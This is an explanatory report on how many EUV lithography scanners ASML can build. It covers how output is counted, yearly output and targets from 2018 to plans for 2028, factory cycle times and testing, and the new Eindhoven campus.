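# How fast ASML can build extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and whether that limits advanced chip capacity

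## What an EUV scanner does and how its production is counted

An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanner prints the finest patterns of a computer chip onto silicon, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). ASML, a company based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer. Outside China, every leading-edge chip process, meaning the most advanced in volume production, uses EUV. A chip factory, or fab, therefore cannot expand its most advanced lines unless it gets more scanners or more work out of the ones it has.

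ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV scanners in its 2025 accounts. Demand for AI chips has since led chipmakers to ask for many more, and this one company's output now affects how much computing power the world can build. Any estimate of that effect depends on what a scanner does in a fab and which of several published numbers is used as ASML's output.

### Printing a chip layer

Chipmakers build up a chip layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. The *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report describes the cycle. The chipmaker deposits a thin film on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The scanner then projects the layer's pattern onto the resist from a mask (also called a reticle), a plate that carries the pattern at four times its final size. One exposure covers a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, so the scanner moves the wafer and repeats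 the exposure, somewhat under a hundred times, until it has covered the wafer. The chipmaker bakes and develops the resist to fix the pattern, etches away the film where no resist protects it, sometimes bombards the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties, and strips off the remaining resist.

The cycle then repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, most with their own mask, and the scanner must align each new pattern with the one below to within a nanometre or two. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

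A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and a larger value means finer printing. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the optics and the process. Engineers can lower it, but not below 0.25 for a single exposure.

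The previous generation, the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanner, uses 193 nm light and keeps a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises its NA to 1.35. At the lowest possible k₁, the smallest structure it can print is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. A standard EUV scanner has an NA of only 0.33, but its wavelength is about 14 times shorter, so it can print 13 nm structures with a less demanding k₁ of about 0.32.

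Chipmakers got below 36 nm with DUV light by splitting the pattern for one layer over several masks and printing it in several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Every additional exposure needs another mask and more processing, and adds another chance of misalignment. Tom's Hardware reports, in *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, that a 7 nm chip takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV alone, against nine with EUV. ("7 nm", like "3 nm" and "2 nm", is the name of a process generation and no longer corresponds to the size of anything on the chip.) SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy EUV scanners, has made 7 nm chips by DUV multi-patterning, though production takes much longer and outsiders doubt whether enough of the chips work. Other chipmakers replaced several DUV exposures with one EUV exposure on the layers whose patterns were too fine for a single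 DUV exposure.

EUV scanners replaced DUV machines only for the finest layers. DUV machines still print most layers, even in the most advanced chips, because those layers are coarse enough for them. A leading-edge fab needs both kinds of scanner, and EUV scanners are scarcer.

### Inside the machine, and who buys it

An EUV scanner has four main modules. The light source fires a laser at droplets of tin, turning them into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The optics, a set of mirrors that ASML buys from the German firm Zeiss, carry the light to the mask and then to the wafer, shrinking the mask's pattern by a factor of four. The mask stage holds the mask, which is also a mirror, and moves it through the beam. The wafer stage moves the wafer in step with the mask and, according to ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*, positions it to within a quarter of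 a nanometre, checking and adjusting its position 20,000 times a second. Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including glass and air, so the machine uses mirrors where older scanners use lenses, and the entire light path runs through a vacuum.

Very few companies buy such machines. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest foundry, a company that makes processors designed by other companies. Intel makes its own processors and wants more foundry customers. Samsung of South Korea makes both processors and memory, while SK Hynix, also of South Korea, and Micron of the United States make memory. The memory they make with these machines is mostly DRAM, a computer's working memory, which AI servers need in large amounts.

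Memory makers are important ASML customers, and they compete with processor makers for its scanners. ASML's *Financial performance*, another part of the 2025 annual report, reports that AI had raised demand for all three large DRAM producers by the end of that year. In the first quarter of 2026, South Korea accounted for 45% of ASML's system sales by value, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The low-NA and high-NA families

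ASML sells two families of EUV scanner. The standard NXE models have an NA of 0.33, and the industry calls them low-NA. The newer EXE models, called high-NA, have an NA of 0.55. The following sequence comes from ASML's product pages and Tom's Hardware.

| Family | Model | Introduction | Chip generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA | NXE:3400B | First model in volume production | 7 and 5 nm logic |
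| Low-NA | NXE:3400C | 2019 | 7 and 5 nm logic |
| Low-NA | NXE:3600D | About 2021 | 3 nm logic, DRAM |
| Low-NA | NXE:3800E | March 2024; current standard model | 3 and 2 nm logic, leading DRAM |
| Low-NA | NXE:3800F | In development, for 2027–2028 | 2 nm logic, later DRAM |
| High-NA | EXE:5000 | December 2023 | Development work |
| High-NA | EXE:5200B | April 2025 | 2 nm logic and beyond, later DRAM |

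ASML released a low-NA prototype with a one-watt light source in 2010, according to its *Our business strategy*, but the source did not reach the 250 watts customers needed to start volume production until 2018. Volume production began with the NXE:3400B, which ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* rates at 125 wafers an hour or more. In 2019 ASML shipped 26 EUV scanners, nine of them the new 3400C. The 3800E is now rated at 220 wafers an hour, so machine counts understate the printing capacity ASML delivers today relative to 2019.

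High-NA machines print still finer features. Under the Rayleigh formula, raising the NA from 0.33 to 0.55 makes the smallest printable feature about 1.7 times smaller. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* promises the same reduction relative to an NXE, with a resolution of 8 nm. Chipmakers want high-NA scanners for much the same reason they wanted the first EUV scanners. Some patterns are now too fine for a low-NA machine to print in one exposure, and a high-NA scanner can print some of them in a single pass.

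High-NA adoption is at an early stage. Intel received the first EXE:5000 as a development platform, Samsung and SK Hynix have since taken high-NA machines as well, and ASML expects the family to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027. But TSMC has ruled out high-NA for its next two process generations, A16 and A14, and will print their finest layers with low-NA machines and multi-patterning. For the next few years, the number of low-NA scanners is therefore the best indicator of chip capacity. Production of the two families does overlap. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* describes the 3800E's new bottom module, which has a faster wafer stage, as common to both.

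A new standard EUV scanner probably costs well over €200 million, though some published prices are lower. Tom's Hardware gives roughly $180 million for an NXE:3800E and $380 million for an EXE:5200B. *Lithography systems*, published by heise online in early 2026, gives €170–200 million for a standard EUV system and about €350 million for high-NA. But ASML's revenue from EUV systems in 2025 was €11.6 billion. Subtracting four high-NA machines at €350 million each and dividing the rest by the 44 low-NA machines in that year's accounts gives an average of about €230 million. If anything, this average is too low, because ASML booked a substantial part of its 3800E income separately, as upgrades to machines already installed. An SK Hynix order in spring 2026 also suggests a higher price. It was worth $7.9 billion for roughly 30 scanners, or over $260 million each, although that sum may include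 some high-NA machines or services.

### Shipped, recognised, ordered, planned, installed

News about ASML's output mixes up several quantities, and the differences are large enough to change an argument about chip supply.

A machine counts as *shipped* when it leaves ASML for a customer and as *recognised* when ASML records the revenue. Under ordinary accounting rules, ASML records the revenue once control of the machine has passed to the buyer. This may happen at delivery or months later, after the machine has passed its tests in the customer's fab. For a mature model, the two counts should stay close over a full year, but they can differ in a single quarter or for a new model. For example, ASML shipped its first EXE:5200B in April 2025, but Intel did not announce until that December that it had finished acceptance testing of its own EXE:5200B.

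The familiar figure of 48 EUV machines for 2025 counts those on which ASML recognised revenue. ASML breaks it down into 44 NXE and four EXE (high-NA) systems, up from 42 and two in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports the same 48 as "shipped" but counts only two high-NA machines for the year. That number probably comes from a release in which ASML (2026) mentioned revenue from two high-NA systems in the fourth quarter alone.

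"Systems sold" figures also need care, because most of the systems ASML sells are not EUV machines. Its 2025 annual report gives system sales of 535 units on one page, including measuring and inspection equipment, and 327 on another, counting only lithography machines, of which 279 were DUV. ASML's quarterly releases use the lithography-only count. ASML (2026) reported selling 86 new lithography systems in the second quarter of 2026, EUV and DUV combined.

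ASML measures orders in money, using two figures. Net bookings, its measure of new orders, cover orders for which it has accepted a written authorisation. Its backlog consists of accepted orders that it has not yet recorded as sales. Bookings reached a record €13.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and the backlog stood at €38.8 billion at the end of that quarter, but neither figure shows when the machines will arrive. The SK Hynix order runs over two years. By October 2026 customers wanted to secure orders for as far ahead as 2030, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*. A jump in orders shows what chipmakers want but gives little indication of what ASML can build next year. Orders have also become harder to track because ASML stopped publishing its bookings in 2026, as heise online noted that April in a second *Lithography systems* article.

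*Yearly production capacity* is the number of machines ASML could build in a year if customers wanted them and suppliers delivered every part. Most statements about future output are about capacity. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, writes that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. A planned figure like this can refer to the factory's pace in December, which in a year of growth is higher than its average pace for the year.

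Finally, the *installed base* is all the scanners in place at customers. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so nearly every delivery adds to the installed base. Fabs print wafers with all of these machines, not just the latest year's deliveries. ASML can also increase the installed base's output by upgrading machines in the field. It reports revenue from upgrades and servicing as "Installed Base Management sales", which were €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

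A hypothetical example shows how much these counts can differ. Suppose a manufacturer starts the year with 200 scanners in use at its customers and five more delivered but not yet accepted. Its production rate rises steadily from 48 machines a year in January to 64 in December, and it ships 56 during the year. Customers accept the five earlier machines and 48 of the new ones, so the manufacturer recognises 53 sales. The other eight new machines are still being tested at the end of the year. Customers also order 80 more machines during the year.

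A journalist could truthfully give the figure for that year as 53, 56 or 80, or as 64 if reporting capacity. The backlog has grown by 27 machines. The number of scanners printing wafers has risen by about a quarter, from 200 to 253, and estimates of how many wafers the fabs can process should start from this number.

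## Yearly scanner output from the first machines to the plans for 2028

ASML's yearly sales of EUV scanners more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, rose by only six machines over the next four years, and are now rising fast again. In the table below, figures for 2018 to 2025 are recognised sales from ASML's annual reports and include both low-NA and high-NA machines. Earlier figures are approximate. The last row is a plan for low-NA machines only.

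| Year | EUV scanners | Change on previous year | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | About 6 in all | – | Pre-production machines |
| 2013–2016 | A few a year | – | Mostly for process development |
| 2017 | About 10 | – | First NXE:3400B machines |
| 2018 | 18 | – | Light source reaches 250 watts |
| 2019 | 26 | +44% | |
| 2020 | 31 | +19% | |
| 2021 | 42 | +35% | |
| 2022 | 40 | −5% | More than 50 shipped |
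| 2023 | 53 | +33% | Includes machines shipped in 2022 |
| 2024 | 44 | −17% | 42 low-NA, 2 high-NA |
| 2025 | 48 | +9% | 44 low-NA, 4 high-NA |
| 2026 (plan) | Around 65 low-NA | +48% (low-NA only) | |

Growth rates for the years before 2018 mean very little because the totals were so small. An increase from four machines to ten is growth of 150%, while the same six extra machines on top of the 42 sold in 2021 would have been growth of 14%. With sales of four machines a year, one customer finishing testing in January instead of December changes the annual total by a quarter.

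Those early totals are also a poor measure of how fast ASML could build, because chipmakers needed only a few machines for process development until volume production began in 2018. That makes 2018 a sensible year from which to measure growth.

### Why 2022 looks like a bad year

ASML shipped more than 50 scanners in 2022, more than in any previous year. It recorded revenue on only 40 of them, two fewer than in 2021.

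The gap came from a change in testing. ASML normally tests a finished scanner at its own factory, takes it apart for transport, and tests it again at the customer's fab. Chips were scarce in 2021 and 2022 and customers wanted their machines sooner, so ASML skipped some of the factory tests and did the final testing at the customer's site, which it called "fast shipment". ASML could record the revenue only after a machine had passed, so many machines that left the factory in 2022 appear in the accounts for 2023.

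The 5% fall in 2022 and the 33% jump in 2023 are therefore partly due to accounting. The average for the two years is between 46 and 47 machines, which fits much better with the 42 in 2021 and the 44 in 2024.

ASML shipped more than 50 scanners in 2022, compared with the 48 it reported for 2025. Some of the 2022 total was a one-off gain, because skipping tests let machines leave the factory earlier without ASML building them any faster. Even so, ASML could probably have made more than 48 in 2025.

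### Is "60 in 2026" growth of 25% or 36%?

Before ASML settled on 65 low-NA machines for 2026, the reported plan was for 60. That plan included no high-NA scanners, so the proper comparison is with the 44 low-NA machines of 2025, which gives growth of 36%. Some reports gave 25% instead because they compared the 60 with all 48 machines of 2025, four of which were high-NA.

Under the newer plan, output grows 48%, from 44 to 65, but it is easy to make the same mistake and compare 65 with 48, which gives 35%. A reported growth figure of "about 35%" for 2026 could therefore be the correct figure for the old plan or a miscalculation for the new one.

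Revenue growth is also sometimes confused with growth in the number of machines. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with investors, records the chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, forecasting that EUV system sales would grow by over 45% in 2026. He meant sales in euros, but the Chinese summary at the top of the transcript applies the figure to the number of machines. The two growth rates are close this year, but they can differ in other years because newer models cost more and high-NA machines cost more still.

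Dassen's revenue forecast roughly fits the plan. EUV system sales were €11.6 billion in 2025, so growth of 45% would bring them to about €16.8 billion. Sales of 65 low-NA machines would bring in about €15 billion at the average price estimated for 2025, roughly €230 million. A handful of high-NA machines and somewhat higher prices could plausibly account for the remaining €1.8 billion or so.

### Growth in three phases

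Single years jump around too much to show a trend, so it is better to calculate the constant yearly rate that leads from the first year of a phase to the last:

growth per year = (last year's output / first year's output)^(1 / number of years) − 1

Output grew from 18 scanners in 2018 to 42 in 2021, or about 33% a year. It then grew to 48 in 2025, or about 3% a year. If low-NA output rises from 44 scanners in 2025 to 110 in 2028, the highest number ASML has discussed publicly, it will have grown by about 36% a year.

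The middle phase was even flatter than 3% suggests. All 42 machines of 2021 were low-NA, since high-NA deliveries had not yet begun. ASML sold exactly 42 low-NA machines again in 2024, and 44 in 2025. Output of the standard machine therefore grew by about 1% a year over those four years. (Why it stalled matters a great deal for judging whether scanners limit chip capacity, and a later section takes that up.)

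The planned expansion is only slightly faster than the one before 2021 in percentage terms, but it is much larger in number of machines. ASML's yearly output rose by an average of eight machines a year from 2018 to 2021. The plans would raise it by about 21 machines in 2026, 20 in 2027 and 25 in 2028. To grow by a third, a company making 18 machines a year has to find parts, people and floor space for six more, while one making 85 has to find them for 28 more.

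The first of these three increases is the largest in percentage terms, at 48%, against about 31% in 2027 and 29% in 2028. It also most resembles a recovery, because 65 machines is less than a third more than the 50-plus that ASML shipped four years earlier, in 2022. The increases to 85 and 110 would take ASML well beyond its previous yearly output, so past performance is a weaker guide to them.

Growth from 18 machines in 2018 to a possible 110 low-NA machines in 2028 would average about 20% a year, well below the three-year rate of 36%. For extending the series into the 2030s, 20% is at least as defensible, because the ten-year average includes a stall and using the three-year rate means assuming there will not be another.

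ASML recognised sales of 302 EUV scanners from 2018 to 2025. Planned deliveries of 65 low-NA machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would add another 260. Most of the scanners in use at the end of 2028 would be less than about five years old. Newer machines are also faster. According to Statementdog, Dassen estimated that the 30% increase in machines in 2027 would increase the wafer capacity added that year by about 45%.

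### ASML's record against its targets

ASML has usually fallen short of its EUV targets, modestly for those set a year ahead and by a wide margin for those set further ahead.

| Year | Target | Result | Share of target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 26 | 87% |
| 2020 | 35 | 31 | 89% |
| 2021 | Up to 50 | 42 | 84% of the upper figure |
| 2022 | About 55 shipped | More than 50 shipped, 40 recognised | Over 90% of shipments |
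| 2025 | Capacity of 90 low-NA a year | 44 low-NA sold | 49% |

In each of the first three years that ASML missed its target, it delivered between four and eight fewer machines than it had aimed for. The pandemic disrupted its suppliers in 2020, but it fell short by the same number of machines in 2019 with no such obvious cause. In 2022 ASML nearly met its target, although the count in its accounts makes it look as if it missed by more than a quarter.

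The figure of 90 machines a year, by contrast, was a target for capacity, not a forecast of sales. ASML announced it in late 2022, when chipmakers were still ordering heavily, and aimed to reach it by 2025 or 2026. Sales of 44 machines therefore do not show whether ASML could have built 90. They do show that a capacity plan made three years ahead can differ from deliveries by a factor of two.

If ASML again reached 84% to 89% of its target, as it did with its one-year targets from 2019 to 2021, it would deliver 71 to 76 low-NA machines in 2027 instead of 85, and 92 to 98 in 2028 instead of 110. Output would then grow 28% to 31% a year from 2025 to 2028, which is still very fast and close to the rate before 2021. If ASML instead missed its 2028 target by the same proportion as its 2025 target, it would deliver about 54 machines in 2028, fewer than it plans for 2026.

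The second outcome looks much less likely for 2027, because customers have already ordered nearly all of that year's machines. For 2028, it would require a sharp fall in demand or a serious production problem. Neither is impossible, so the 2028 figure should have a wider margin of error than the 2027 one.

ASML has been raising its targets during 2026 instead of missing them, which is some reason to doubt its plans less than the old record suggests.

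### How the plans rose during 2026

In April, ASML (2026) expected total sales of €36–40 billion for the year and wrote that customers had raised their expected demand for its products. Before July, low-NA output was expected to be 60 machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027.

ASML raised both in July. It put its low-NA capacity for 2026 at around 65 machines, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was "investigating" another 30% for 2028. The company's release did not give machine counts for the two later years. Analysts on the call calculated about 85 for 2027 (65 × 1.3) and about 110 for 2028 (85 × 1.3), and Dassen then used both numbers in his answers. Because the percentages and the results are both rounded, a difference of two or three machines between reports is not meaningful.

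Dassen told investors that orders nearly covered the 85 machines planned for 2027. He described 85 as a balance between what customers wanted and what ASML was asking of its suppliers, and said the company would see what else it could do if customers needed considerably more. For 2028, ASML had received a significant number of orders but not yet enough for all 110 planned machines, and Dassen declined to say what share they covered. He said ASML was preparing for 110 anyway because the signals from customers were strong, and that it had not had so many orders two years ahead for a very long time. The chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, added that ASML could make both increases in its existing buildings.

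In the same month ASML raised its 2026 sales outlook to €43–45 billion, an increase of €6 billion at the midpoint. Very little of that can have come from additional EUV scanners, since five more low-NA machines at €230 million each would add just over €1 billion. Increases in ASML's revenue forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how many scanners it will deliver.

By September, ASML was looking for ways to build more than 110 machines in 2028, and most new orders were for delivery that year, according to JPMorgan analysts who had met Dassen. Their note was covered in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The story gives ASML's 2027 output as "at least 80". This is probably the older minimum and not a cut, because adding 30% to 80 gives only 104, while adding it to 85 gives about 110, the figure in the headline.

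ASML confirmed the general direction on 14 October 2026 with its third-quarter results. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes Fouquet as expecting that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reported the same warning. In July he had still told an analyst that ASML had the capacity to meet demand, though he warned that demand had not settled.

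ASML gave no new number of machines in its October statement. Fouquet said that the company was looking for ways to extend its capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond", which suggests that he sees little room to go far above 85 machines in 2027.

| Year | Low-NA machines | Earlier figure | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Around 65 | 60 | Expected shipments |
| 2027 | About 85 | At least 80 | Planned capacity, nearly all ordered by July |
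| 2028 | About 110 | None | Under study, with ASML looking for ways to exceed it |

The demand behind the 2028 figure is partly forecast. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that a customer's interest in ordering is not a sale, and that customers can still change the forecasts behind the shortfall ASML expects. ASML has to commit money and staff and order parts well before it delivers a machine. If customers then cut their plans, it could end up with idle capacity, much as it did with the plan for 90 machines a year.

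### How likely the 2026 figure is

Most of 2026 has passed, so the plan for 65 is easier to judge than the later ones. In the second quarter, Statementdog records EUV system sales of €3.8 billion, including one high-NA machine. Taking off about €350 million for that machine and dividing the rest by €230 million gives roughly 15 low-NA scanners. Fifteen a quarter is a pace of 60 a year, so ASML needed only a moderate increase in the second half to reach 65. (The true number may have been a little higher, since ASML sold quite a few of the older and cheaper 3600D machines in the first half.)

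Sales of new and used systems rose from €6.6 billion in the second quarter to about €8.4 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure is the €11.7 billion in total sales that Nordqvist gives, minus €3.29 billion for servicing and upgrades. Not all of the increase came from EUV, because ASML had also expected to deliver many more DUV immersion scanners in the second half than in the first.

ASML expects sales of €14.2–15.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, about a third of the year's total. Because so many deliveries fall close together, a few late acceptances could reduce the number of machines counted in 2026 sales to 61 or 62 and raise the 2027 number by the same amount.

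### High-NA machines come on top

All of these plans exclude high-NA machines. In 2022 ASML set a target of 20 high-NA machines a year by 2027 or 2028. It sold four in 2025 and one in the second quarter of 2026. When an analyst on the July call asked how many it could make in 2027 and 2028, Fouquet did not give a number. He said that supply would follow demand and that the push for more low-NA machines was not taking anything away from high-NA.

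Demand for high-NA machines will probably stay low for a while. According to the JPMorgan note, as reported by KSL, adoption will start in 2028, with more meaningful use over the following decade. If ASML sold ten high-NA machines in 2028 alongside 110 low-NA ones, its accounts would show 120 EUV scanners, and comparing that total with 110 would repeat the mistake that turned 36% into 25%.

ASML has scheduled a fuller update of its long-term outlook for 10 June 2027. Until then, 85 machines is a reasonable central estimate of low-NA capacity in 2027, and deliveries are more likely to fall somewhat below that than far above it. For 2028, a range of about 90 to 110 fits both the company's plans and its record. To exceed 110, ASML would have to find capacity that it was still looking for in October.

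## Assembly, testing and installation at ASML

Until recently an EUV scanner spent about 22 weeks in ASML's factory before it shipped. ASML now wants to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The company hopes to reach its output targets for 2027 and 2028 without new buildings, in large part by making this cut.

### From separate modules to a working scanner

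ASML buys about 80% of its bill of materials, the parts that go into its machines, from suppliers. It assembles the scanners at its factory in Veldhoven, where teams first build the large modules in separate rooms. In October 2019 a visitor from EUV Litho, which organises workshops on the technology, saw projection optics at several stages of construction in one room and a mask module surrounded by vacuum pumps in another. At the time, the factory was finishing almost two scanners a month.

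Technicians join the modules in a bay, a section of clean room that ASML calls a cabin. Creating a bay takes much more than clearing floor space. In slides about early EUV bays, Stoeldraijer (2009) listed one megawatt of electrical power for each, plus 52 cubic metres of cooling water and 12,000 cubic metres of extracted air an hour. The bays also had 750 metres of fixed ducting and a 13-ton crane that staff could move between four of them. Today's machines have far stronger light sources and probably need more power.

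Assemblers install and align the modules and then test the result, according to ASML's job advertisement *Assembler/Dismantle technician*. ASML's measurements include how closely the patterns from one scanner line up with those from another, since a fab may print successive layers of a chip on different machines. Slides from ASML (2023) show this measurement for each NXE:3600D at its factory acceptance test, where the permitted error was 1.1 nm, compared with 1.5 nm for the older 3400C.

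After the tests, a separate team dismantles the scanner and its light source, locks the moving parts and packs everything for transport. Yolanda van Norden of ASML told the logistics company DHL that the largest machines fill 20 trucks and three Boeing cargo aircraft. Raaijmakers writes in *Doing nothing is not an option* that logistics is a major concern for ASML's engineers from the moment they start planning a new machine. By 2009, long before volume production began, ASML had tested whether the shipping containers would fit into a Boeing 747.

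At the customer's fab, ASML's field engineers reassemble the scanner, calibrate it and repeat the acceptance measurements. The clearest dates for this stage come from high-NA machines, which are larger and probably take longer to install. Guru3D reported in 2024 that calibrating Intel's first high-NA scanner would take several weeks to months after assembly. SK Hynix had finished assembling an EXE:5200B by early September 2025 (van Gerven, 2025, *SK Hynix installs high-NA EUV production tool*). ASML had shipped the first machine of that model in April, so transport and assembly took at most about five months, not including acceptance testing.

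Customers wait more than a year for an EUV scanner after ordering it, so even the old 22-week stay in the factory was less than half of the wait. Cutting that stay by six or seven weeks speeds up delivery only slightly. It matters more for how many machines ASML can build.

### How cycle time determines output

A bay holds one machine at a time, so the number of machines a factory can finish depends on how many bays it has and how long each machine stays:

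machines per year = number of bays × 365 / cycle time in days

A hypothetical factory with 20 bays and a cycle time of 146 days can make 20 × 365 / 146 = 50 machines a year. If it cuts the cycle time by 30%, to about 102 days, the same 20 bays can make about 71. Output rises by 43% because each machine takes 0.7 times as long, and 1 / 0.7 is about 1.43.

Going from 22 weeks to 15 or 16 would raise the possible output of each ASML bay by 38% to 47%. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many bays ASML needs for its plans, as shown here for low-NA machines.

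| Machines a year | Bays needed at 22 weeks | Bays needed at 15.5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (sold in 2025) | 19 | 13 |
| 65 (plan for 2026) | 27 | 19 |
| 85 (plan for 2027) | 36 | 25 |
| 110 (under study for 2028) | 46 | 33 |

These are estimates, not ASML's figures. They assume that a machine stays in one bay throughout, but teams build some modules elsewhere, so the true number of bays is probably lower.

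The comparison between rows is still useful. About 19 bays were enough for 2025's output at the old pace and would be enough for 65 machines at the new one. The shorter cycle could therefore account for nearly all of the growth planned for 2026, but building 110 machines would take about 14 more bays than ASML needed in 2025.

ASML may well have room for 33 bays already, if it completed most of the expansion it planned in 2022. That plan was for a capacity of 90 machines a year, which would have needed about 38 bays at 22 weeks per machine.

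All of this assumes that enough parts arrive. If ASML shortened the cycle by six and a half weeks but still received parts for only 65 machines a year, about eight machines would leave the factory earlier. Output would rise for one year and then return to 65. A lasting increase requires more of every module, including the mirrors from Zeiss.

### What ASML is changing in 2026

Dassen described three main changes in July 2026. The first is to shorten the test protocol so that each machine spends less time in its bay.

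The second is to use more of the bays for production. Prototypes and research machines were occupying some of them, and ASML is looking for other places to put these so that every bay can produce machines for customers. This would increase the number of bays in the formula rather than shorten the cycle. Moving the machines could slow research if the replacement space is worse, and ASML still has to bring the next low-NA model, the NXE:3800F, into production.

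The third change is that ASML is asking its suppliers for the same kind of improvements. According to Statementdog's transcript of the July call, Dassen said ASML and its suppliers had already spent heavily on the items that take longest to obtain, and now wanted as much output as possible from that investment.

An analyst on the call asked how soon a decision to add capacity would lead to more shipments. Dassen didn't give a number of months, but offered the planned increase of 30% a year as a guide and said ASML was raising its rate of production every quarter. An increase of 30% a year is about 7% a quarter. Fouquet said ASML had the space and "the recipe" for the two 30% increases, and the remaining question was how fast it could carry them out.

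ASML also needs more people outside the factory, because field engineers have to rebuild every additional machine. In a video interview that ASML (2026) published with its July results, Fouquet partly credited the installation teams for the higher output in 2026 and said the company was expanding its teams.

### The risk of testing less

Testing at the factory lets ASML find faults while its technicians, spare parts and designers are nearby. If a fault appears only in Taiwan or Arizona, the customer's expensive machine sits idle until it is repaired, and the replacement part may have to come from the Netherlands. Shorter tests would free factory bays sooner, but could make these delays more likely.

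In slides on building machines "right first time", ASML (2023) argued for finding faults early through design reviews, early involvement of suppliers, and feedback from the factory and from machines in the field. Factory tests supply part of that feedback. With fewer tests, ASML could take longer to notice a recurring defect in a supplier's module, and by then it may have shipped several machines with that defect.

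ASML can probably drop some tests safely, though. It takes each scanner apart after the factory tests, so engineers already repeat part of the work at the customer's site, and the customer still checks the machine before accepting it. ASML has also sold the current model, the NXE:3800E, since 2024 and should know by now which tests rarely reveal faults. Dassen expects this model to make up most deliveries in 2027. The case for shorter testing is weaker for the first 3800F machines, and the average cycle time could rise again for a while as ASML introduces them.

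ASML's high sales count in 2023 suggests that most of the machines for which it skipped factory tests in 2022 eventually passed, but it does not show how much extra work engineers had to do at customers' sites.

Some tests may also move to the customer's fab instead of being dropped. They would take up clean-room space there, which is scarce too, and the time of ASML's field engineers. Customers would still gain if the extra time on site were shorter than the time saved in Veldhoven. A scanner that left the factory six weeks earlier and needed three more weeks of work at the fab would start printing wafers three weeks sooner. If it needed eight more weeks, it would start two weeks later than before, even though ASML's shipments had gone up.

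TNW reports that Dassen responded to the worry about quality by saying ASML saw "opportunities to reduce the testing protocol and still maintain quality", and that customers were open to the idea. Their openness is some evidence that the change is safe, because a faulty scanner would reduce their output. But they are short of scanners and have no other supplier, so they may be accepting a risk that they would refuse if demand were lower. Outsiders can't easily check Dassen's assurance, though one sign of trouble would be a growing number of shipped machines that had not yet passed their acceptance tests.

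### The second campus in Eindhoven

ASML is also preparing for the years after 2028, when its existing buildings may no longer be enough. On 8 September 2026 it started construction of Brainport Industries Campus North, its second large industrial site in the region. Sterling's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion* describes the site as about 35 hectares of undeveloped land near Eindhoven Airport, about 7 km from the factories in Veldhoven. The first phase will include clean rooms, logistics and offices.

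The first phase should be ready in 2029 and will have room for at least 3,000 employees, according to ASML (2026). That is too late to help with the planned increases, and Dassen had already told investors in July that the campus was for the period beyond 2028. Even in 2029 the gain may be small at first, because ASML will have to equip the bays and move its teams. Most of the 3,000 people will come from existing ASML sites, so the move will free up space in Veldhoven but will not immediately add that many workers.

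The opening date has changed several times. Tom's Hardware's *ASML accelerates 50-football-fields-size mega expansion plans in the Netherlands* reported that ASML appeared to have brought it forward from 2030 to 2028. *ASML's BIC expansion gets the final green light* (Roos, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the company still hoped to have 5,000 employees there by early 2028. By September it was talking about at least 3,000 people and completion in 2029. The March and September statements may refer to slightly different milestones, since people can move into one building before the whole phase is complete, but it looks like a delay of a year or more.

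ASML also plans a "flow factory" on the campus, based on methods from the car and aircraft industries, that should speed up the production and installation of scanner modules. If this means that machines or modules move from one workstation to the next, as cars do, the slowest workstation would determine the factory's output, and the number of bays would matter less than it does now.

### Permits, power, housing and staff

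The campus shows how long it takes to add factory space around Eindhoven. ASML signed a letter of intent with the city in April 2024, and the first phase will be finished about five years after that. Since the signing, demand for scanners has gone from weak to more than ASML can supply.

Getting permits and land took nearly two of those years. Eindhoven's council approved the zoning changes in March 2026 by 35 votes to 6, according to Techzine's *ASML to build large new campus in Eindhoven*. Six of the nine landowners had accepted the city's offer, and the council authorised the city to go to court to acquire the land from the other three. The project also needed a nitrogen permit, because Dutch rules restrict construction that would add to nitrogen pollution in protected nature areas. The province granted one under a special arrangement, citing the worldwide strategic importance of ASML's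 machines, and a company without that status might have waited much longer. Improving nearby woodland will offset the damage to nature.

Electricity is another limit. At the 2009 figure of one megawatt per bay, 33 bays would need 33 megawatts, not counting the rest of the factory. In 2024, ASML threatened to build new factories abroad unless the authorities guaranteed electrical connections, issued building permits and improved the roads.

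The workers will need housing and transport. Dassen named housing, infrastructure and available talent as preconditions for the investment, according to TweakTown's *ASML signs letter of intent in Eindhoven*. The article reports $2.7 billion in new funding from the Dutch government. ASML has committed €93 million to local transport, including cycle paths and an underground bus station in Eindhoven.

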